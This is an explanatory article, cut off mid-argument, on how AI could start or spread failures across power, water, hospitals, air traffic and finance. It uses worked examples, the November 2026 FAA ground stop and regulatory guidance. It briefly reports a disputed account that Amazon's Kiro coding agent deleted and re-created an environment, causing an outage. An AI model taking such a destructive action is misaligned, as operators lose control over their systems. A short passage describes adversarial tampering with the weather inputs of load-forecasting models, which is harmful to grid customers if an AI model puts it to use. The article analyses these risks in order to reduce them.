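# Cascading failures from AI in critical infrastructure

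## What makes a failure cascade, and where AI enters

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose loss would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy: power, water, finance, health care, communications and, on most governments' lists, transport. These systems depend on each other. A water utility needs electricity for its pumps, a power company needs data lines to monitor its substations, and a hospital needs water, power and data lines. A failure in one system can therefore spread to another, and engineers were studying how this happens long before control rooms used machine learning.

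Operators of critical infrastructure are now adopting AI, from statistical models that forecast tomorrow's electricity demand to agents, which are programs built on a large language model that use software tools to carry out a series of steps. The worry is that a faulty, attacked or widely shared AI system could start a failure or make one worse, and that the failure would then spread from service to service. How justified this worry is depends partly on AI and partly on how connected systems fail, with or without AI.

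### Cascades and common-mode failures

In a cascading failure, the loss of one part causes the loss of others, which cause further losses. For example, when an overloaded power line switches off, its current moves onto neighbouring lines, which can then overload too.

In a common-mode failure, several systems fail at once because they share a weakness, without one bringing down the next. For example, if a hundred water plants use the same controller, and a bug in its software shuts it down at midnight on a particular date, all hundred plants stop together.

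These two kinds of failure look similar because many things break within a short time in both, and people loosely call both "cascades". But failures form a cascade only if the later ones would not have happened without the first. The power line failures meet this test, because the neighbouring lines would have been fine if an engineer had kept the first one in service. The water plant failures do not, since the other ninety-nine plants would have stopped even if an engineer had kept one running by hand through midnight.

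The remedy depends on whether the failure is a cascade. Spare capacity can stop a cascade, as can cutting the connection it travels along, but neither would help the water plants. Their operators need either a mix of controllers or a repair before midnight.

Some cases fall between the two. A single point of failure is a component whose loss alone stops everything that depends on it. If a hundred clinics keep their records with one hosting company and its data centre fails, the outage closes all hundred but spreads no further. It becomes a cascade if the closed clinics send their patients to a hospital that doesn't have the capacity to treat them.

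### Ten power lines

A simple calculation shows why the same fault can be minor one day and disastrous another. In this example, ten power lines share a load of 800 units equally, so each carries 80. Protective equipment disconnects ("trips") any line that carries more than 90. When some lines drop out, the remaining lines share the full 800.

| Normal load per line | Lines lost | Load on each surviving line | Outcome |
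|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 800 ÷ 9 = 88.9 | The rest hold |
| 80 | 2 | 800 ÷ 8 = 100 | All trip |
| 85 | 1 | 850 ÷ 9 = 94.4 | All trip |

Whether one failure spreads depends on how much spare capacity the other lines have. If a tree takes out one line when each is carrying 80 units, the damage stops there, but at 85 units the same tree blacks out everything. The tipping point is 81 units per line, because the nine remaining lines, each with a limit of 90, can carry 810 in total. To survive the loss of two lines, the operator would have to keep the normal load at 72 or below, which means paying for a fifth of every line's capacity to sit idle on an ordinary day.

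In real grids, current divides according to the electrical properties of each path rather than equally, and lines rarely trip all at once. Still, grid planners use this kind of test. Their N−1 rule requires the system to survive the loss of any single component. The ten lines meet that rule at 80 but fail it at 85.

People can interrupt the cascade if they have time. If two lines fail when each line is carrying 80 units, the remaining eight can carry 720 of the original 800, so an operator who quickly disconnects a tenth of the customers keeps the power on for the rest. The time available may be many minutes or less than a second, depending on how engineers have set the protection.

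A common-mode failure can also set off a cascade. Suppose two of the ten lines have the same wrong setting in their protective equipment, and both trip at once in a cold snap. The other eight then overload and trip too. The N−1 rule doesn't protect against this, because it is designed for faults that occur one at a time.

### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. This was one of several large outages that month. The FAA's network failed much as the ten power lines did, with messages in place of electric current.

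Air traffic controllers talk to aircraft and receive radar data over a telecommunications network maintained by a contractor, L3Harris. According to CP24's *Cause of U.S. flight systems failure identified, contractor says* (2026), the routers involved in the failure carry radio signals from FAA facilities to the antenna that can reach a given aircraft, and carry the pilot's signals back. L3Harris was moving the network from old copper wire to optical fibre and had finished more than 70 per cent of the work.

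The trouble started at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where technicians tried and failed to install a new router on 21 October. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, described the attempt to a House committee, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). When the technicians returned on 13 November, the router still could not configure itself properly because of a fault in the primary fibre line, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through".

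Once running, the router began sending connection attempts, which spread into the network through a backup copper line. The FAA put the rate at roughly 1,000 attempts every four to five seconds (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). An ordinary modern web server could handle those 200 to 250 attempts a second, but the network's older equipment could not. A router that technicians had installed in Texas a few weeks earlier was also malfunctioning.

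By about 3:30 p.m. Eastern, the flood had disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. Signals came and went, at times on both the primary and backup lines, MPR News reported, so the backups did not give controllers the margin they were supposed to. ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026) puts the first instability at 3:36 p.m. and the order to stop all departures at 3:54, with some 3,500 flights in the air. L3Harris eventually blocked the two sites sending the flood, in El Dorado and in Amarillo, Texas, and the network stabilised. The FAA lifted the stop at 8:15.

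Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, according to an FAA count cited by Hanson, though the agency cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all the cancellations. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) gives a wider count of more than 18,000 disrupted flights, with 1.5 million passengers affected over three days.

The outage was mostly a cascade. When L3Harris blocked two sites, the rest of the network recovered, which is strong evidence that the later losses depended on the first. But the 17 centres did not cause one another's failures. They all relied on the same flooded network, and L3Harris has not explained why the flood reached centres so far apart. Unlike the earlier steps, the last was a human decision. Officials grounded the aircraft as a precaution, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, a public page of questions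 and answers. In the example of the ten lines, this is equivalent to disconnecting customers to save the system.

There may have been a common-mode element too. The FAA identified the routers where the flooding began as made by Juniper, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) owns. It then switched off the function concerned on more than 60 other Juniper routers and stopped installing new ones. These precautions suggest the agency suspected that other Juniper routers had the same weakness.

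The parties still disagree about where the fault lay. Bedford calls the bad installation a preliminary root cause. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a circuit's recent switch from copper to fibre, and has asked a manufacturer to change its software. HPE says its device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it, and that the software request concerns another company's router (Burke, 2026, in *L3Harris Technologies*). The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack, and investigators have reported no AI cause. All the explanations offered concern network equipment, though the FAA's was still preliminary on 1 December.

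A similar failure occurred in 2009, when a technician from Harris, the company that later became L3Harris, misconfigured a router. The resulting outage delayed 820 flights. eWEEK's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure* appears to describe the same event. It reports that Harris installed a replacement router during planned maintenance, and that the router did not switch over to its backup and took down a second major node of the system in Georgia. Pilots could not file flight plans in the usual way, so hundreds of them sent their plans by email or fax. This manual fallback, the ability of staff to run a service by hand or with simpler equipment when automation fails, kept some aircraft moving, though slowly.

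### Three roles for AI

An AI system in a control room can have one of three roles. It may advise staff, who decide and act themselves. For example, a model forecasts that demand will peak at six o'clock, and a dispatcher decides whether to start another generator. It may act after approval, preparing a switching order and carrying it out once the dispatcher agrees. Or it may act alone, within limits the operator has set, and the dispatcher finds out afterwards.

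The roles differ in how much else has to go wrong before a mistake reaches the equipment. Bad advice does harm only if somebody follows it, and a bad order that needs approval does harm only if somebody approves it. Whether that person catches the mistake depends a good deal on how long they have to check the order and how sound the previous orders were. A dispatcher who has approved four hundred sound orders in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely. A system that formally requires approval can therefore drift towards one in which the AI in effect acts alone, without anyone changing a setting. When the AI does act alone, only its limits and the protective equipment can keep its mistake from affecting the physical system.

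An AI could have played any of three roles in the El Dorado failure. As an adviser, it might tell the technician that the configuration error is harmless, but the technician would still have to force the router through. If it needed approval to act, it would write the configuration and load it once the technician agreed. Acting alone, it would manage the whole move from copper to fibre and retry any installation that failed, possibly at dozens of sites before anyone connected the radar trouble with the routers. A single router would cause the same flood in each case, but the AI's role would affect the chance that someone stops the flood from starting and the number of places where it starts.

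Infrastructure already uses machines that act without human approval. The equipment that trips an overloaded line could not do its job if it had to wait for an operator. But it follows a fixed rule that engineers can write down and test against known conditions. A trained model's behaviour is harder to predict in conditions unlike its training data, and an agent with access to many tools can take many more kinds of action than opening a breaker.

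AI can also help contain a cascade. After the ground stop, US transportation secretary Sean Duffy complained that L3Harris had taken too long to find the source of the flood, and the company promised better monitoring and detection. Software that only advised operators might have prevented much of the afternoon's disruption if it had identified the two noisy sites within a few minutes.

### The argument in three premises

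Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, are concerned with much more extreme outcomes than a day of cancelled flights, but they make a methodological point that applies to smaller disasters too. An initial failure, its spread and the failure of the barriers against it each need an explanation of their own, and evidence for one step does not carry over to the next. Split up in this way, the argument that AI could cause cascading failures in critical infrastructure has three premises:

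1. Essential services come to depend on AI.
2. Many of those AI systems can fail together.
3. The failure then spreads faster than people can contain it.

In the first premise, a utility depends on an AI forecast if, for example, it has dismissed its human forecasters or its staff would act on the forecast even when it was wrong. A utility that uses the forecast but could do without it for a week does not depend on it in this sense.

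The second premise is about how many of the ten lines fail at the start. It covers the wider worry that many operators, perhaps in several sectors, will lose their AI or receive the same wrong answer from it in the same hour, and that the spare capacity each had counted on borrowing from its neighbours will be missing too. Sienicki and Sienicki give the usual reason for believing this, which is that failures may become correlated when essential institutions rely on shared models or infrastructure. A cascade does not strictly require correlated failures. In November two sites were enough to disturb a national network, and one badly placed AI system might be enough to stop a service.

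In the third premise, containing a failure means preventing further losses, which can happen well before anyone repairs the original fault. On 13 November, about 18 minutes after the first instability, the FAA stopped sending more aircraft into airspace that its controllers could not reliably watch. Reopening that airspace took until 8:15.

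## How one faulty or attacked AI system can stop an essential service

A single AI system can stop a service only if the service depends on it and nothing catches the AI's error before it reaches the equipment. The likelihood of this differs a good deal between a power grid, a water plant and a hospital. US agencies have mostly described the risk in general terms.

### The US guidance of 2024

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published AI safety guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. They draw on an analysis by CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, which had collected AI risk assessments from the federal agencies responsible for each sector. CISA sorted the risks into three types. The definitions here follow GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress:

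- Attacks using AI: someone uses AI to plan, automate or enlarge an attack, for example by generating messages that trick an engineer into revealing a password.
- Attacks targeting AI systems: someone manipulates an AI system that supports infrastructure, so that it behaves harmfully.
- Failures in AI design and implementation: the AI malfunctions because of the way people planned, built or ran it, with no attacker involved.

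Attackers can use AI against a utility that has no AI of its own, so these attacks reveal little about dependence, but they may be the most pressing of the three. Attackers already use AI to find vulnerabilities and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond, according to *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report from the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group. (OT, or operational technology, is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers.) But attackers often need nothing so advanced. In 2026, attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the devices involved had default passwords or none, and should never have been on the internet (Greig, 2026, *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*).

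DHS recommended four steps from an existing federal framework for AI risk: govern, map, measure and manage. For a utility that forecasts demand with AI, governing would include naming the person responsible for the forecast. Mapping would mean listing every decision that relies on the forecast, and measuring would mean tracking its errors, especially in unusual weather. To manage the risk, the utility might set an error limit beyond which dispatchers stop using the forecast.

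In November 2024 DHS released a framework that divides responsibility among five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector (Akin Gump, *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, 2024; Security Today, *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure*, 2024). A utility that buys a forecasting model can't inspect the data centre where the model runs or the data its developer trained it on, so the utility has to rely on other companies for part of its safety.

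Both documents are voluntary, and much of the government work behind them has stopped. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had required the sector assessments. DHS abolished the advisory board that had worked on the framework, effective 7 March 2025, according to its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). New sector assessments are on hold while the administration reviews its infrastructure policy.

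The agencies had 90 days to write the assessments they completed in January 2024. None of the 17 measured both how likely a harmful event was and how much damage it would do, and only one estimated likelihood at all. The US guidance is therefore based on a list of things that could go wrong, with almost no estimate of how often they would. GAO asked DHS to fix its instructions to the agencies, but in July 2026 it still listed that recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027.

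### A wrong forecast on the grid

Suppose a model forecasts that electricity demand will peak at 20,000 megawatts (MW) tomorrow, but the actual peak will be 22,000 MW. The grid operator schedules power stations to supply 20,000 MW and keeps another 1,500 MW in reserve. Unless somebody notices the error, the grid will be 500 MW short at the peak.

Staff have the first chance to catch the error. Day-ahead forecasts usually miss by a few per cent, so a gap of 2,000 MW should stand out to a dispatcher who compares the forecast with a second one or with demand on a similar day last week. If nobody checks, actual demand will probably be well above the forecast by noon. That leaves time to start fast gas turbines, buy power from neighbouring grids or ask large customers to cut back. As a last resort, the dispatcher can disconnect 500 MW of customers in rotation, a little over 2 per cent of demand.

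If the dispatcher does none of this, the generators slow down under the excess load, and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 60 cycles a second (50 in Europe). Protective relays, which follow fixed rules and need no forecast, then disconnect blocks of customers until supply and demand match. A wider blackout would happen only if the relays also failed or disconnected too few customers. The frequency would then keep falling until power stations shut down to protect their machinery, which would worsen the shortage.

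An attacker could also cause a bad forecast. Yize Chen, Yushi Tan and Baosen Zhang tested this in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They took standard models that predict demand from past demand and weather forecasts, and altered only the temperatures the models received from an online weather service. Their hypothetical attacker knew neither the forecasting model nor the layout of the grid, but could still raise or lower the demand forecast at will. They found that the altered forecasts could raise the cost of running the grid and leave customers without power. They did not attack a working grid, where staff could check the temperatures against a second weather service and would have hours to notice the discrepancy.

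### A misread sensor at a water plant

A water plant adds chlorine to kill germs. Suppose it normally adds 2 milligrams per litre, of which 1 reacts with impurities and 1 remains to protect the water on its way to the tap. An AI controller adjusts the dose using a sensor that measures the remaining chlorine. The sensor gets dirty and reads almost zero, so the controller raises the dose.

The outcome depends largely on the pump's capacity. If the pump can deliver at most twice the normal dose, the water ends up with about 3 milligrams per litre, below the US limit of 4, which regulators apply as a yearly average. If it can deliver five times the normal dose, the concentration reaches about 9 milligrams per litre. The same sensor fault is then an emergency, and the plant may have to stop supplying water or tell customers not to drink it.

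A pump's maximum dose doesn't protect customers if the sensor reads too high, because the controller then cuts the dose and under-treated water leaves the plant. Engineers can guard against that with a minimum dose that the AI cannot change, and with a second sensor that triggers an alarm when the two readings don't match. Staff can also test a sample by hand, and a tank of treated water between the plant and its customers gives them some hours to do so.

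Of these safeguards, the physical ones are harder to defeat in an attack. Someone who has broken into the controller may also be able to change a dose limit or silence an alarm in its software, but cannot remotely increase the pump's capacity.

### A bad alert or a missing tool in a hospital

Hospitals have fewer physical safeguards of this kind, so more depends on the staff. Many hospitals use software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested one such model, sold by the health software company Epic, on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays.

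A doctor who examines the patient can catch either kind of error. But staff may come to ignore the alerts because so many are false, or feel reassured when there is no alert. Patients can die as a result, but the hospital stays open, so this harm is different from the loss of a service.

An unavailable tool is more likely to close a department. Suppose the radiologists in an emergency department can read 12 scans an hour with an AI tool that drafts their reports, and 8 without it. Ten scans arrive each hour. When the tool fails, the queue grows by two patients an hour, so 12 are waiting after six hours. At some point the hospital starts sending ambulances elsewhere. If the tool runs on a supplier's cloud, nearby hospitals may have lost it as well.

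Spare capacity is the safeguard here, as with the ten power lines. If the tool failed, a hospital with enough radiologists to read ten scans an hour unaided would have a tiring day, but its queue would not grow. The hospital loses that margin if managers use the time the tool saves to cut staff, even though the AI only drafts reports for doctors to check.

### How much AI controls

The January 2024 assessments give the best official picture of how US infrastructure uses AI. The sector agencies listed more than 150 beneficial uses. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, the agencies told CISA that sectors had adopted AI mainly for functions that were already partly automated, and expected to use it for more complex ones later. Predictive models were the most common type. Sectors used AI relatively little for forecasting,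 optimisation and simulation, where outputs are more uncertain or the logic is more complex.

CISA grouped the uses into ten categories by purpose, such as event detection, forecasting and customer service. A category like "performance optimization" could cover both a model that recommends a setting and one that changes it, so the categories don't show what share of AI systems make changes rather than only recommend them. The assessments are also nearly three years old, and AI agents have become far more capable in that time.

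Later guidance by CISA and the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), written with agencies from five other countries, describes where industrial sites tend to use AI. It follows the Purdue model, a standard scheme that sorts a site's devices and networks into levels, from sensors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, close to the equipment, where they spot anomalies, predict maintenance needs or advise operators. Large language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

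Some modern controllers near the bottom of the control hierarchy are exceptions, running small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping a process in a safe state. The agencies also expect suppliers to sell more devices with built-in AI that modifies control. An operator could therefore acquire AI that acts on equipment through a routine replacement purchase, without deciding to adopt it.

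### Amazon's outage of December 2025

There are few publicly known outages in which AI itself may have failed. One possible case is a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that AWS engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper's sources said the agent had chosen to "delete and re-create the environment".

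Amazon rejects this account. In a statement reported by The Decoder, it called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". It blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong access permissions, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it.

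Both accounts could be true. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved, and an agent can delete an environment only if somebody has given it permission, so the permissions may have been too broad and the agent may have used them badly. It is unclear whether an engineer with the same permissions would have deleted the environment. Amazon's internal report might settle that, but the company never published it, and the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

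A second dispute began in March over reports that AI-written code had caused several outages on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that its cause was unrelated to AI, and that the newspaper had already corrected some of its claims. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, mocked Amazon's two rebuttals as a move from "informing" to "coping".

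Even by the newspaper's account, the December interruption took down a billing tool, which is far less essential than a water supply. The incident is better evidence of how permissions limit damage. Whoever set up the role determined, perhaps without realising it, how much harm one bad action could do, just as an engineer does when choosing the chlorine pump.

### Principles for AI in operational technology

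The guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC addresses this kind of decision. Its four principles are to understand AI and its risks, check whether a given use in operational technology is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, because problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also recommend sending data out of the OT network to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection into the network. A model that receives pump readings this way can still give bad advice, but neither the model nor an attacker who controls it can use that link to send the pump a command.

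Each AI-enabled process should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and operators should set thresholds for when it does. Staff should learn to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. When buying equipment, operators should ask whether it works without a constant internet connection and keep the right to switch off its AI features.

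In one of the agencies' examples, a fictional company considers an AI system that would predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk they list for a wrong prediction is that the company replaces equipment too early. But missing a failure is more likely to stop a service, particularly if staff have cut back their inspections because they trust the system.

Requiring human approval has a drawback too, because people are slow. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue for matching human oversight to the task. They would let AI act without routine human involvement when people cannot react in time, such as when balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, provided engineers have built in safety limits. AI could also run steady operations while a person watches and can step in, but it would need approval before restoring service after an outage. In a crisis,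 people would set the goals and limits because, they reason, a crisis is often unlike anything in an AI's training data. They offer no measurements, but protective relays already perform split-second tasks without human approval, and engineers can keep them as a separate layer of protection around an AI system.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, the act doesn't ban fully automated operation, but developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and, where relevant, build in limits that the AI cannot override.

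### Can staff still run the plant?

If an AI system mostly advises staff, losing it is likely to do little harm only while they can still do the work without it. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that workers who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Staff get less practice at working without the system the longer it gives good advice.

The warning is plausible, but the agencies cite no measurements to support it. Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during bowel examinations. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least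 one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so changes in patient mix or workload could explain part of the drop, and control-room work differs from endoscopy. But the doctors were experienced, and the decline appeared within months.

The most recent figures for industrial sites come from a survey of 696 practitioners published in November 2026 by the SANS Institute, which sells cybersecurity training. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15 per cent said their critical processes could run safely by hand, without central control systems, for more than 48 hours. Another 34 per cent said they were partly capable, and 40 per cent did not know. Sixty-eight per cent said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe risk.

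Security executives were much more confident. In a separate SANS survey, all who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the company's office IT, and 62 per cent expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Hinton (2026) points out in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that the questions differed and that SANS did not say how many executives took part. Seven security vendors sponsored the research, and the answers are the respondents' own estimates.

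The figures also don't show that manual skills are declining. A SANS survey, apparently from 2023, found that 56 per cent of organisations had a documented and exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. That is a much less demanding test than 48 hours of safe production by hand, so the two numbers can't be compared.

The survey question was also about losing the whole central control system, which is much worse than losing an AI. When a plant's AI adviser fails, its conventional automation normally keeps running, and far more than 15 per cent of sites could probably cope with that. So the sceptic is right about many present uses of AI. The survey is better evidence of dependence on automation in general, which built up over decades. The sceptic's case is weaker where operators have removed the conventional system the AI replaced, or let go of the people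 who knew how to work without it.

An operator can find out whether its staff can manage without the AI by switching it off on a quiet day. Such tests are not routine even for control systems as a whole. Hinton reports that 29 per cent of organisations in the survey test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16 per cent have never formally tested them.

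## Why many operators' AI systems could fail together

A grid or hospital that loses its AI can get help from its neighbours only if their AI still works, so it is much worse for operators to lose their AI on the same day than on different days.

Suppose three services are each down 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three are down together 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. Now suppose they all use the same AI model, and failures of that model cause a tenth of each service's downtime. The model then stops all three at once 0.1 per cent of the time, or nearly nine hours a year.

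Each service still fails 1 per cent of the time, so no operator would see anything unusual in its own records. Improving their own equipment would do little to reduce the nine hours, because halving the failures that don't come from the model would barely change the total. Enabling one of the services to keep running without the model would help far more.

### Outages, shared flaws and similar mistakes

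The AI tools that a dozen hospitals use to draft reports on scans could fail together in three ways. The simplest is an outage at a single company's data centre that hosts all the tools. Second, the hospitals might all use the same model, and an update could make it misread images from a common type of scanner, causing the same errors at every hospital. Finally, the hospitals might use models from different companies that make similar mistakes, perhaps because the developers trained them on much the same images, few of which showed a certain rare fracture.

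Staff notice an outage within minutes, but a flawed model can produce wrong drafts for weeks before anyone spots the pattern. A second data centre running the same model protects against outages but not against a flaw in the model. Moving half the hospitals to another company's model limits the damage from a flaw, but only if the two models make mistakes on different scans.

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence written for governments by an international group of experts, has changed its explanation of this risk. The first edition (2025) attributed the risk to market concentration. A leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so few companies develop one, and a problem with one widely used model could affect finance, health care and other critical sectors. The report also noted that there was little research on predicting or mitigating single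 points of failure in AI.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that reliance on a small number of models "creates single points of failure". It also raises the possibility that separately developed models process information in similar ways and so make similar mistakes. If they do, having more suppliers would give less protection against simultaneous failures.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

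Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 language models made the same mistakes. They compared models in pairs and counted only the questions both got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice among them would have produced a match a third of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that usually had ten choices, the average was 42 per cent, against 12.7 per cent for random choice.

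Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for these similarities. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, so a buyer would have gained almost no variety by choosing both. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

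The researchers also simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the power of 20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20 per cent. The employers' judgments were far from independent, although some of the gap is appropriate because an unsuitable applicant should do badly everywhere.

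How much of the agreement is excessive depends on the baseline it is compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can agree more often than chance predicts just because some questions are harder than others. The random-choice baseline for Kim and colleagues' figures is also easy to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to both people and models.

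A high correlation between AI models' errors can be misleading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect match. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models faced the same outcomes, which can raise the correlation on their own. Two people who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without having shared any information.

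Why the models agree matters little to an operator. If neighbouring grids' forecasts go wrong on the same days, neither grid will have the reserve the other expected from it. The reason matters more for judging whether AI has made things worse, because human forecasters may struggle on the same days. To show that AI has made things worse, a study would have to compare the models' shared errors with those of the experts they replace. These results also come from general-purpose language models, while the AI closest to pumps and breakers is mostly narrower predictive models, which may have less in common with each other.

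### Four weaknesses in finance

Regulators have studied shared AI failures most closely in finance. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists four main weaknesses that AI could make worse.

- Third-party dependence: many banks rely on the same few suppliers, so trouble at one supplier reaches many banks.
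- Market correlation: firms whose models have similar designs or training data may buy and sell the same things at the same time.
- Cyber risk: attackers can use AI, and a bank's own AI gives them new ways in, such as tampering with the data a model learns from.
- Model risk, data quality and governance: a bank may rely on a model whose answers it can't explain, or whose training data it can't check.

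The last two can start inside a single bank, but they can become shared problems when banks use the same supplier. For example, a security hole in a widely used model exposes every bank that uses it.

The Board's case study divides the generative AI supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications that staff use. Chips are the most concentrated layer, and a few global companies dominate cloud computing. Some companies sell in several layers, so a bank may get both its model and the cloud it runs on from the same supplier.

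A bank that buys a fraud detector from one company and a chatbot from another may still rely on the same cloud provider for both. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, reduce this dependence because a bank can run them on its own computers. But if many banks download the same model, they still share its flaws.

The Board's tests for a dangerous dependence include how critical the service is, how few suppliers offer it and how easily a customer could switch. In October 2025 it judged that financial firms still made limited use of generative AI for critical functions. Some of the best figures on suppliers come from a survey of UK firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run every two years. The figures below are from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*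 (2026).

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI uses or systems that come from outside suppliers | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Same share among systems that firms rate highly material | – | 35% | 53% |
| Top three suppliers' share of reported cloud relationships | – | 73% | 79% |

Different firms answered each time, so the trend is rough. The bottom row shows the number of relationships, not how much work depends on them, and the three suppliers would not normally fail together. The rise from 35 to 53 per cent is more worrying because it concerns systems that firms consider important. Only 24 per cent of firms said they understood their outside systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report.

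### What supervisors can't yet measure

In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board asked its members how they monitor AI. It received 28 replies, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collect data on adoption, but fewer than half do so every year and none more often. The answers are also hard to compare, because some banks report a model they bought and modified as bought, while others report it as their own. Surveys generally leave out the AI suppliers, though a supplier is well placed to know how many banks use the same model.

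Market correlation is harder still to monitor. Few authorities collect data on it, and they have no direct measure, such as a stress test of how AI models interact. The Board found little empirical evidence that AI-driven correlations affect market outcomes, but it cites a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variability of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. If the outages caused those changes, enough traders already relied on ChatGPT for its outages to affect the market, though the effects fell far short of a crisis.

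The Bank of England has since become more worried. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warns that more capable agents and open-weight models are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, and are tying firms together through common technologies and providers. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that many agents responding to similar information could cause larger price swings and strain liquidity (the ease with which firms can raise cash or sell assets without moving the price much). The Bank is separately concerned about the complex borrowing that pays for AI investment, which would be a danger even if every AI system worked perfectly.

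### How similar traders could deepen a crisis

The Committee worries about herding, in which many market participants make the same trade at the same time because they copy one another or reason alike. Herding can turn a common-mode failure into a cascade because each sale lowers the price for everyone else.

Suppose ten funds have each borrowed 85 to buy a bond priced at 100, and each fund that sells lowers the price by 2. If bad news arrives and nobody sells, the price stays near 100 and every fund stays solvent. But if nine funds sell, the tenth owes 85 on a bond worth 82. Each fund therefore has a stronger reason to sell as more of the others sell, which economists call a strategic complementarity.

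Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a game-theoretic model to argue that AI makes such crises faster and more severe. Applied to the ten funds, the argument runs as follows:

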